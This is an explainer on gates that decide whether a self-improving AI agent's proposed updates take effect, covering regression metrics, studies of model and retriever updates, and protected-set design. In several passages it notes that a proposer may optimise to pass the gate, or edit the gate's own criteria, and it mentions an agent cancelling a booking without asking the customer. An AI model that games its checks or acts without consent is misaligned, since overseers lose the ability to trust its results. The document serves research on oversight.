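# Gating an agent's self-updates: what the gate costs and which regressions it prevents

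## What an update gate decides and how regressions are counted

An update gate is a procedure that decides whether a proposed change to an AI agent takes effect. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, run code and keep notes from one job to the next. Many agents now also propose changes to themselves, based on their own successes and failures. A change that repairs one behaviour can break another, possibly one that users rely on. Software engineers call this a regression. The designer of a gate chooses what evidence it uses and how much loss to accept for how much gain.

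### How an agent changes itself

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model's weights and the harness, which the paper calls the "scaffold". The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The harness is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. An update is a lasting change to either part. The gate does not apply to temporary state, which is anything the agent discards when the task ends, such as a working plan or the conversation so far.

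The weights and the harness are updated differently. The agent's attempts at tasks become training data, which a separate training procedure uses to change the weights. The agent can edit the harness directly by rewriting an instruction, storing a memory, adding a tool or patching its own code. It can also save a skill, a reusable routine or set of instructions, which may be stored in any of these places. Ren and colleagues rate harness updates as faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, which use more compute and change behaviour across tasks. This difference affects how strict a gate has to be, because an operator can delete a bad line from a prompt, but undoing a bad weight update means going back to an older copy of the model and losing whatever else the training had added.

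The loop around the update is the same in either case. A proposer, which may be the agent or a second model, suggests a change. The system adds the change to the incumbent, the version now in use, to produce a candidate. It runs the candidate on a set of cases, ideally the same ones it runs the incumbent on, and the gate applies its rule to the results. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes the new incumbent; otherwise the current incumbent stays in use, and in both cases the loop repeats with the next proposal.

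*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that nearly all research effort has gone into the proposer, and the usual acceptance rule is to keep a change if the score on a small test set went up. A gate with that rule is a greedy gate. SkillOpt, which edits a document of workflow and tool-use rules for an otherwise frozen model, uses a greedy gate, and *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) took SkillOpt's gate as the baseline for a stricter one.

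### Who holds the veto

The gate can be a person. EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving heuristics, and Ren and colleagues say it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive heuristics by hand. A human reviewer can notice damage that nobody wrote a test for, but can hardly keep up with hundreds of proposed edits in a run. Some current systems add occasional human inspection, according to ZayxShawn, but the automatic check in every round still uses the score.

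A test suite can instead decide whether an update is kept. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a behavioural rule for itself after a failure, and an external program decides whether the rule persists. That program replays up to three recorded failures of the same kind, along with a protected set, which is the cases of correct behaviour that a candidate must not break. The protected set here is very small, with at most two sessions where the agent had done well on at least some measures. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the rule must raise the target score by at least 0.05 on at least one of the failures. A fall of 0.05 or more in any measured score on any replayed case vetoes the rule, however much the rule improves the target score.

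Statistical rules also check whether the test results could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues' gate accepts an edit only if it fixes more cases than it breaks, by a margin larger than chance would plausibly produce, and it also caps the share of previously solved cases that the edit may break. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) sets three limits for each lesson an agent proposes to store, on the gain, on the failure rate in probes meant to refute the lesson, and on regression elsewhere. A lesson about flight booking (if the user asks for a round trip and gives both dates, select round-trip mode before searching) failed none of its 16 probes and showed 0.6% regression, so it was stored. A lesson about calendar events had a high gain on its target task, but the gate rejected it because it also fired when the user wanted to cancel an event or change only a reminder. A greedy gate that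 checked only the target task would have accepted both.

An update gate could require a proof instead of a test. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. But the machine can rewrite any of its components, including the theorem prover, so an update can change the check itself.

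An update gate, as meant here, sits outside the agent's control. Tayebati and colleagues put the evaluator, the gate, the replay records and the log of past promotions beyond the reach of the agent's tools. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) likewise bars the improver from editing its own acceptance criteria, and also requires that an operator be able to revert any adopted change in a single step. Both address the concern that a proposer able to anticipate the gate may optimise for passing it rather than for improving, a problem Moser, Frolov and colleagues describe as routine in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). An external gate stops the agent from loosening the criteria, but a proposer can still learn what tends to pass.

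### Four outcomes behind one average

Suppose a gate has 1,000 test cases. The incumbent is right on 800 of them and the candidate on 830. A greedy gate compares 80% with 83% and accepts. Matching the two versions case by case gives more detail:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent right** | 750 (both right) | 50 (negative flips) | 800 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 80 (positive flips) | 120 (both wrong) | 200 |
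| **Total** | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The candidate fixed 80 cases and broke 50. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classifiers, introduced the terms "positive flip" for a case the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, and "negative flip" for the reverse. The 130 flips are the discordant pairs, the cases that exactly one version gets right.

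The incumbent's correct cases are the both-right cases plus the negative flips. The candidate's are the both-right cases plus the positive flips. Subtract one from the other and the both-right cases cancel:

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / all cases = (80 − 50) / 1,000 = 3 percentage points

So the change in the average shows only the difference between the number of cases fixed and the number broken. Totals of 800 and 830 could come from a candidate that fixed 30 cases and broke none, or from one that fixed all 200 of the incumbent's errors and broke 170 cases that used to work. A greedy gate treats both candidates the same. If the gate has already run both versions on the same cases, distinguishing these candidates requires only a record of each version's result on each case, with no further runs.

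Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's behaviour changes considerably. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same architecture (ResNet-152) and training data but different random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, yet their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images. Assuming an even split between fixes and breaks, the researchers estimated that replacing one classifier with the other would make 5.2% of all images newly wrong, with no gain in accuracy. Average accuracy also doesn't show how regressions affect individual users. In an example from *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), an update improves automatic photo tags across all users, but one person's searches, which used to work, start returning the wrong pictures.

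The table assumes that each case has a clear right or wrong answer and that a version gives the same result every time. For agents, both assumptions are often false. When scores are graded, the designer has to choose how large a drop counts as a break; Tayebati and colleagues chose 0.05. An agent may also complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with no update in between, so some of the 50 negative flips could be due to chance.

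### Negative flip rates and their denominators

Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as regressions divided by all cases, which gives 50/1,000, or 5%. Wang and colleagues divide by the cases the incumbent had right, which gives 50/800, or 6.25%. The two figures are close when the incumbent is strong but far apart when it is weak. If the incumbent were right on only 100 of the 1,000 cases and the candidate broke 50 of those, the rate would be 5% on the first definition and 50% on the second.

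A regression rate can be calculated over all cases or over only those the incumbent got right, and neither choice is uniquely correct. Dividing by all cases puts losses on the same scale as accuracy, so the example shows 8 points gained and 5 lost. Dividing by the incumbent's correct cases gives the chance that a case that used to work fails after the update, which seems closer to what a gate is for. Readers need to know which denominator each published regression rate uses before comparing them.

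Comparing negative flip rates across test sets can also mislead. Every negative flip is an error by the candidate, so the rate over all cases can't exceed the candidate's error rate, here 17%, and accurate candidates will tend to look safe simply because they make few errors. Yan and colleagues therefore also report a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent. That expected rate is the incumbent's accuracy times the candidate's error rate, which in the example is 0.80 × 0.17, or 13.6%. The relative rate is 5/13.6, so the candidate breaks about 37% as many cases as an unrelated model of the same accuracy would.

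### Backward compatibility, from software to models

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if the new system still supports the programs built for the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to machine learning by analogy, with a person's expectations in place of the old programs. In its example, a doctor uses a system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy and learns over a year that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then ships a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor has no way of knowing this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

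Strict compatibility would mean that the new model gets every input right that the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues thought this difficult to achieve in practice and instead proposed a score, the fraction of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) call this score backward trust compatibility in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*. In the worked example it is 750/800, or 93.75%, which is 100% minus the 6.25% above.

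They paired it with a second score, backward error compatibility, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. Here that is 120/170, or about 71%; the other 29% of the candidate's errors are new. The first score measures how much earned trust the update preserves, and the second measures how familiar the remaining mistakes are. Familiarity matters because people and programs work around known errors. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that checks scanned receipts against a blacklist of spoofed company names such as "G00gle llc." If a text-recognition model that is better overall starts reading those zeros as letters, the name looks genuine and the fraud passes.

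Trust compatibility can mislead when the candidate is very accurate. A candidate with only 10 errors in the 1,000 cases, all of them new, would score 98.75% on trust compatibility and zero on error compatibility. But error compatibility can fall when a candidate fixes more old errors. If the candidate still broke 50 cases but fixed 180 instead of 80, it would make 70 errors, only 20 of them old, and its error compatibility would drop from 71% to 29%, although the update was plainly better. A gate that required a minimum error compatibility would count those fixes against the candidate, so the score is probably more useful as a warning to whoever maintains the workarounds.

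"Compatible" has another meaning in machine learning. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020), a new model is compatible if the numerical codes it produces for images can be compared with those already stored from the old model, which saves reprocessing the whole collection. A compatible model can still introduce regressions. When Yan and colleagues tried a backward-compatible training method, the negative flip rate went from 6.44% to 6.39%.

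### Stability, plasticity and the gate's two errors

The stability-plasticity dilemma, an old problem in learning systems, underlies all of this. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) explains that a system needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep what it has. Too much plasticity makes it keep forgetting, while too much stability prevents it from learning.

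The extreme case of forgetting is catastrophic interference, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated in 1989 by training a small neural network on addition. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the network first learned 17 sums involving the number one perfectly, then trained on 17 sums involving the number two. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the first set had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. The network used the same weights for both sets, so adjusting them for the new sums overwrote the old ones. Sharing weights is also what allows a network to generalise, which is why the problem is hard to fix.

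Most regressions are milder than this and can occur without a new task. Srivastava and colleagues retrained a simple credit-risk model on identical data, changing only the random seed, and measured an average trust compatibility of 94.5% and error compatibility of 78.3%. Regressions can also occur when the weights are frozen. Tayebati and colleagues draw a parallel with McCloskey and Cohen for the rules that accumulate in a harness, where each rule may be useful alone but the combination may still break something that worked. A stricter gate moves the whole system toward stability, whatever kind of learning it uses.

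An update gate can let through a harmful or useless update (a false acceptance) or block a good one (a false rejection). Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses the corresponding rates, which are the probability of accepting an unsafe change and the probability of accepting a safe one.

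These definitions depend on what counts as a good update, and standards differ. If a higher overall score is enough, accepting the candidate in the worked example is correct (supposing the 1,000 cases are representative). By Bansal and colleagues' strict standard, it is a false acceptance, because the candidate gets 50 inputs wrong that the old version got right. ZayxShawn counts an acceptance as false if accuracy on fresh cases doesn't rise, and as harmful if it falls; accepting the candidate would be neither. A gate with no reported false acceptances can therefore still have repeatedly let regressions through.

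A gate can easily avoid rejecting good updates by accepting everything, or prevent all regressions by rejecting everything. Scrivens notes that a gate that rejects everything trivially satisfies the safety condition but accomplishes nothing. With the candidate above, it would keep the 50 cases working and leave the other 80 wrong.

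## How often updates break what worked before

Researchers have found regressions in almost every update they have checked case by case. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) and *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) together cover 84 combinations of update and test. Average performance rose in 80 of the 84, but all 84 contained cases that the incumbent handled and the candidate did not. These regressions ranged from under 1% to 55% of the incumbent's correct cases.

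### Replacing the model and keeping the prompt

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studies language models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. The study kept the grading prompt fixed and swapped in successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. The models graded query-passage pairs from two public collections, and people had already graded the same pairs from 0 to 3. A pair counted as a regression if the older model gave exactly the human grade and the newer one didn't. With a prompt that asks directly for a grade, the regression rate was 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but only 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

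These rates depend heavily on the prompt. With a second prompt, the model rates the passage against a list of questions about the query, and the ratings are then converted into a grade. This prompt lowered the rate for the GPT Mini update from 28.0% to 11.5%, but raised the rate for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash from 4.8% to 11.5%. So an operator can't assume that a model's reported regression rate applies to their own prompts. If a gate uses a language model to score the candidate, upgrading that scoring model can also change verdicts that used to be correct.

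The rates must be shares of all pairs, although Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the judgements GPT-4o Mini had got right. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on 56% and 60% of pairs in the two collections, and GPT-5 Mini on 36% and 39%, a drop of about 21 points. Losing 28% of the older model's correct judgements would have lowered accuracy by only about 16 points. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of the pairs its predecessor had got right.

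Sheng and Lu measure regressions as a share of the old model's correct answers. They tested five updates to open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The lowest regression rate was 2.6%, for Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on grade-school maths, and the highest was 55.2%, for Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 on the harder MATH benchmark. Mistral's overall accuracy on MATH still rose by 1.8 points. The old version had solved only 449 of about 5,000 problems, so losing 248 of those had little effect on the average.

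Some of these flips probably happened because the model guessed correctly before the update and wrongly after it, so no ability was lost. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the flip rates were 29% to 47%, and the models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. If the incumbent is weak, a protected set built from single correct answers would contain many lucky guesses.

### Replacing a retriever

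A retriever fetches the passages that a language model answers from, so swapping it is a harness update. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, a long-established keyword-ranking formula, with three neural retrievers (BGE, E5 and SPLADE) on three question sets. A query counted as a success if the top k results included at least one passage judged relevant, with k set at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The neural retrievers succeeded on more queries than BM25 in all 45 combinations of retriever, question set and k. They still failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the queries that BM25 had succeeded on at k = 1, and on 1.9% to 12.4% at k = 10.

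| Update | Test | Share of all cases | Share of incumbent's correct cases | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Relevance, direct prompt | 28.0% | about 48% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Relevance, direct prompt | 22.6% | about 38% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Relevance, direct prompt | 6.7% | about 29% | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Relevance, direct prompt | 2.3% | about 5% | Yu and colleagues |
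| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Grade-school maths | about 2% | 2.6% | Sheng and Lu |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | about 5% | 55.2% | Sheng and Lu |
| BM25 to BGE | Natural Questions, k = 1 | 5.6% | 37.5% | Irankhah and Arif |
| BM25 to E5 | Natural Questions, k = 10 | 1.8% | 3.9% | Irankhah and Arif |

The table includes two tests of the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. The update broke about 38% of previously correct judgements in one test and 2.6% of previously correct answers in the other, so how much breaks depends at least as much on the task as on the update.

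The measured loss also depends on how success is defined. Questions in the HotpotQA set need evidence from more than one passage. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to appear in the top ten, instead of just one, the loss on that set rose from about 2% to between 12.3% and 17.3%. A gate that required only one relevant passage would have missed most of that loss.

They also checked whether the lost passages made correct answers wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model answered the 143 HotpotQA queries that BGE had broken at k = 10. It had already answered 119 of them wrong with BM25's passages, so only 24 correct answers turned wrong. Nine correct answers also turned wrong in a random sample of 143 queries where both retrievers had succeeded. If the sample is typical, that would be about 400 of the 6,341 queries that the retrieval check counts as preserved. Nine cases give only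 a rough estimate, but a gate that tests one component could easily miss most of the regressions that users would see.

Smaller changes broke fewer queries. On Natural Questions at k = 10, adjusting one parameter of BM25 lost 20 to 23 of its 1,600 successes, while switching to a new retriever lost 63 to 97. Combining the old retriever's results with the new one's also reduced losses. Merging the BM25 and BGE rankings cut the broken queries on that set from 97 to 23, though the net gain fell from 1,177 queries to 873. On HotpotQA, alternating passages from the two lists cut the losses from 143 to 40 and raised the net gain from 604 to 669.

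### An agent that writes its own rules

Tayebati and colleagues provide the most detailed count for an agent that edits itself. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Detection.** An outside evaluator scores the agent's work after each turn. It raises an alert if a score has gone ten readings without a meaningful gain and its best value is still below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below its best.
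2. **Notice.** If a closer check of the agent's tool calls or results confirms a failure, the system saves the session for replay. It posts a notice in a workspace that the agent can read.
3. **Proposal.** The agent reads the notice, inspects the record of what went wrong and writes a rule in plain language. The rule takes effect provisionally.
4. **Validation.** The gate replays saved sessions with the rule in place, compares the new scores with the recorded ones and applies its 0.05 thresholds for gain and loss.

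When replay is unavailable or still inconclusive after three attempts, the gate monitors the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect whether the rule breaks something else.

The experiment had 16 matched pairs of runs, one for each combination of four models and four task sets. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The task sets were 168 tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), ten command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), and two sets of customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. In each pair, the same agent ran with and without the rule-writing system, on the same tasks in the same order, with four attempts per task and a single random seed.

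The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. It decided 803 of these cases by replay, accepting 420 and rejecting 383. Of those rejected in replay, 172 showed no improvement on the failure that prompted them. The other 211 fixed that failure but worsened behaviour that the gate was protecting, in one case lowering a task-completion score by 0.60. These 211 were a third of the 631 rules that fixed their own failure in replay, and a gate that tested only the triggering failure would have accepted all 631.

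The remaining 1,503 proposals went through the forward trial. About two thirds of the accepted rules (824 of 1,244) therefore passed the gate without a result from the protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, where each replay would have required rebuilding the whole task environment, the gate accepted all 70 proposals.

Agents with the system had a higher average task-completion score in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. In the largest such comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, the score went from 0.701 to 0.723. These gains don't show that the gate helped, because the comparison was with an agent that wrote no rules. Tayebati and colleagues designed a version that would accept every rule immediately but did not run it. Without that test, nobody knows whether the 211 rejected rules would have done harm, or whether the benefits of faster learning would have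 outweighed any harm.

In one run, performance declined as accepted rules accumulated. GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld started 0.017 ahead of the agent without rules and ended 0.016 behind it, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last. Each rule had passed the gate individually. The rules may have conflicted, or the extra text may have distracted the model; the data don't show which. A further check that replays all saved cases under the current rules didn't catch the decline. It covers only sessions saved after a failure, and it looks for drops of at least 0.05 on a single case, not a small loss spread over many tasks.

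Luna's decline is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.022, but Tayebati and colleagues report performance over time for five runs, and chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme in five runs about one time in ten. Three of the five runs trended upward, and GPT-5.6 Terra kept its advantage on AppWorld as its number of rules grew from 10 to 47.

The whole system cost 1.72 times as much to run, up from $177 to $304. About $93 went to diagnosing failures and writing repairs. Tayebati and colleagues report a wall-clock time increase of roughly 1.7 to 7 times, but their timings for individual runs give about 2 to 8.8 times. Most of the delay came from waiting for the evaluator after each turn.

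### Flips without an update

Running the same agent twice shows how many tasks flip between pass and fail by chance. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 computer-use tasks. It passed 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. Since the totals were equal, half of those changes were from pass to fail, so comparing the two runs as incumbent and candidate would have given a negative flip rate of about 8.6%. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of web-development tasks flipped between identical runs of one model and 12.7% between identical runs of another, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

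The amount of noise also depends on the agent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the share of tasks whose results varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Sonnet, on the same 50 tasks. An 8% negative flip rate could be entirely noise for one agent and mostly real for another, so a gate needs to compare repeated runs of the incumbent to measure the flip rate that noise alone produces.

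Noise could have inflated the 211 rejections in Tayebati and colleagues' study. Recorded failures are partly due to bad luck and recorded successes to good luck, so repeating them tends to bring their scores closer together. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found this pattern in its repeats. Even with no new rule, replaying the sessions would therefore tend to improve the failures and worsen the protected cases, as if a rule had fixed one thing and broken another. Checking four scores in each of five sessions also gives 20 chances for a fall of 0.05. If each had an independent 2% chance of happening at random, the gate would reject about a third of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays agree.

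The small protected set, by contrast, lowers the count because it lets some harmful rules go undetected. The gate checks at most two protected cases and doesn't choose them for their relevance to the new rule. If a rule broke 10% of everything that used to work, two randomly chosen cases would both miss the damage 81% of the time. The true number of harmful rules could therefore be higher or lower than 211. Still, the count shows that rules that help in one place often appear to hurt in another, even when the gate checks so few cases.

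Repeated runs can separate real losses from noise. Xu and Wu ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each on 900 questions in science and other graduate-level subjects, olympiad maths and instruction following. They counted a regression only if the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false changes. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three benchmarks, but 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions regressed.

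Running each question once is much less reliable than running it several times. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asked small Llama and Qwen models each question ten times. Xu and Wu report that one run per version would have missed 42% of the questions whose results had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose results hadn't. Most of the other rates above come from single runs. Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times and found that overall accuracy barely moved, but the GPT-5 mini result shows that a steady average doesn't rule out changes in individual cases.

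### Updates that nobody tested

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied updates with no gate. Six models repeatedly rewrote expert-written skills. They were told to find problems and make improvements, but had no tasks or results to learn from. Each rewrite replaced the previous one. On 87 automatically checked tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. All six models ended up worse off, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored with no skill.

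The rewrites mostly removed what the models wouldn't have written themselves. Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. After thirty rounds of rewriting, 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Putting the missing points back recovered much of the lost performance. The study doesn't show how much performance a gate would have preserved, because the models were also working without feedback. But it suggests that a protected set should include cases that depend on unusual details supplied by an expert.

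A correct update can also cause a regression. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent with limited space for skills deleted the least-used ones to make room. When its tasks moved from geometry to number theory, new skills pushed out geometry skills that still worked. Testing each new skill by itself would not reveal this loss.

Averages can also hide the worst outcomes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn one kind of simulated trading task, then exposed them to three unrelated ones and retested the original ability. Scores sometimes fell even for an agent that never updated, so they subtracted that agent's losses from the other agents' losses. Eight of the nine learning methods lost less than the agent that never updated. SkillOpt, whose greedy gate was described earlier, lost more. Its excess loss averaged 0.5 on the benchmark's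 scale, but 5.2 in the worst tenth of results.

### Whether better models regress less

The evidence is mixed on whether regressions become rarer as models improve. Yu and colleagues found that regression rates fell over successive Gemini Flash releases in 2026, to 2.3% for version 3.8. But those releases came within three and a half months of each other, so the low rate may reflect small changes between versions rather than greater ability. Mistral's worst result came from the update from v0.2 to v0.3, so a minor version number doesn't guarantee few regressions.

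Xu and Wu's results for the GPT series suggest the opposite. Compared with the previous update, the update from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher share of regressed questions in maths (15.0%, up from 6.0%) and instruction following (13.3%, up from 8.3%), but a slightly lower share on the graduate-level benchmark (4.4%, down from 5.0%). Much of the instruction-following loss came from exact formatting, as the average score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 under more lenient marking. A person might not notice the formatting errors, but a program that parses the output could fail.

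More capable models don't seem to edit more carefully by default. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies, lost performance like the others in Guo and colleagues' rewriting experiment. After thirty rounds, it had kept only 7% of the expert points that it wouldn't have written itself, compared with 37% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Better models do regress less on tasks they have nearly mastered, where they make few errors of any kind. Xu and Wu deliberately avoided such tasks by choosing benchmarks where the models answered many questions correctly only some of the time, and by rejecting several popular benchmarks that were too easy. Their rates are therefore probably too high for routine work, but may be a fair guide for the harder tasks a self-improving agent is still learning.

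## Choosing the cases a gate protects

A gate can catch a regression only on a case it runs. The gate in Tayebati et al. ran at most two protected cases per proposal. How many regressions a gate catches depends on which cases the operator protects and how reliably the grader scores them.

### What belongs in the set

Past successes will usually make up most of the set. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability tests, which an agent should mostly fail at first, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. When an agent starts passing a capability test reliably, the test can move to the regression suite. An operator should measure that reliability over several runs. If the current agent passes a case half the time, it will pass one run and fail the next a quarter of the time, and the gate will report a regression that no update caused.

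A gate can also protect partial successes. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, a session that failed on one measure still counts as a past success on the measures where it did well. If the agent made the right tool calls but didn't finish the job, the gate can still protect those calls.

Fixed failures belong in the set too, so that a later update can't undo a repair unnoticed. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures from the bug tracker and support queue. Each repair also needs a case where the repaired behavior would be wrong. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it paired questions that needed a search, such as the weather, with questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If it had tested only questions that needed a search, an update that made the model search for everything would have looked like an improvement.

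Random sampling tends to miss rare but serious cases. If one request in a thousand involves closing an account, a random sample of 500 past requests has a 61% chance of containing none, so the operator has to add such cases by hand. Safety cases also have to be added deliberately, and they often need their own grader. For example, an airline agent that cancels the right booking without asking the customer first will pass a check of the final database. Tayebati and colleagues measured only task performance, and they note that their gate would protect safety or permissions only if the evaluator also reported on them. The gate should count safety regressions separately, because three of them barely change an average over a thousand cases.

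### Separate cases for proposing, selecting and measuring

The proposer needs failures to learn from, the gate needs cases to test updates on, and the operator needs cases that neither has used to measure what the accepted updates achieved. If one set serves all three purposes, the proposer can write updates that work on those cases and few others. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested 36 skills from existing methods, and 21 of them raised the score on their training tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, 5 of the 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

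In *EvoSkill v2*, Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) describe a system in which one model rewrites another agent's skills. They divided 218 Excel tasks into 57 for proposing updates, 57 for validation and 104 for the final measurement. The proposer works on a machine that receives only the first 57 tasks, with the agent's attempts and scores, so it can't read the others. The system accepts every update and uses the validation tasks only to track progress. In a gated system, the protected set would belong with the validation tasks, where the proposer can't read it.

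A random split can put tasks with the same answers in both sets. Some groups of ten Excel tasks share a single answer workbook, so Huang and colleagues kept all tasks with a common workbook, formula family or template folder in the same set. Fixed failures raise a similar problem because the proposer has already studied them. An operator could add a hidden variant of each one, with different names and numbers, to check that the repair is general.

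The held-out cases should also be set aside before the first update. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) does this and turns off the agent's learning during held-out tasks so that the agent doesn't learn from the cases used to test it.

### Replaying recent batches

A protected set grows over time, and running all of it for every proposal gets expensive. Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessEvolve*, replay only recent cases. Their system shuffles the training tasks into batches of 40 and works through them:

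1. The agent attempts the 40 tasks, and an optimiser model proposes harness edits based on the failures.
2. Another model checks the edits. It sends them back if they copy training questions and answers into the harness or add more than five worked examples. After three unsuccessful revisions, the system drops the proposal.
3. The candidate runs the current batch and the two before it. The gate accepts if accuracy on the current batch doesn't fall and accuracy on each earlier batch falls by no more than 0.025, which is one case in 40.
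4. After the last batch, the system scores the accepted versions on a validation set, keeps the best one and starts again.

The replay limits the net loss on each batch but doesn't protect individual cases. A candidate that breaks ten cases in an old batch and fixes nine others passes, because its net loss is only one. Cases more than two batches old are also unprotected until the next shuffle brings them back. And one case in 40 is a tight limit for a noisy agent. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) found that rerunning an unchanged agent changed the outcome on 8% of airline customer-service tasks. At that rate, if gains and losses are equally likely, an update with no effect would fail the check on the two earlier batches about a third of the time.

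Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy on questions about telecom networks from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without the check for copied answers and added examples, the final score was 80.1%. They didn't test the system without the replay check, so nobody knows how many regressions it prevented.

### Picking out the cases most likely to break

If the operator could predict which cases an update will break, they could run only those and need fewer tests. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that would identify these cases, using the same five model updates and six benchmarks they used to count regressions.

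Some signals came from a single version of the model: its confidence (the probability of its answer), the margin between its two highest-scoring options, and how widely it spread its attention over the question. For the others, Sheng and Lu compared the two versions, measuring the divergence between their probabilities for the answer options, the difference in the probability they gave to the same generated text (likelihood drift), the divergence between their next-token predictions, and the distance between their internal states.

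A signal might look useful only because it tracks confidence, which is easy to compute. To check for this, Sheng and Lu fitted a logistic model to predict regressions from the new version's confidence, then added one other signal and tested whether predictions improved on cases not used for fitting. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen regression gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that still works. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

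| Benchmark | AUROC, old version's confidence | AUROC, new version's confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.85 | not applicable |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | not applicable |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.54 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
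| HumanEval (code) | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 |
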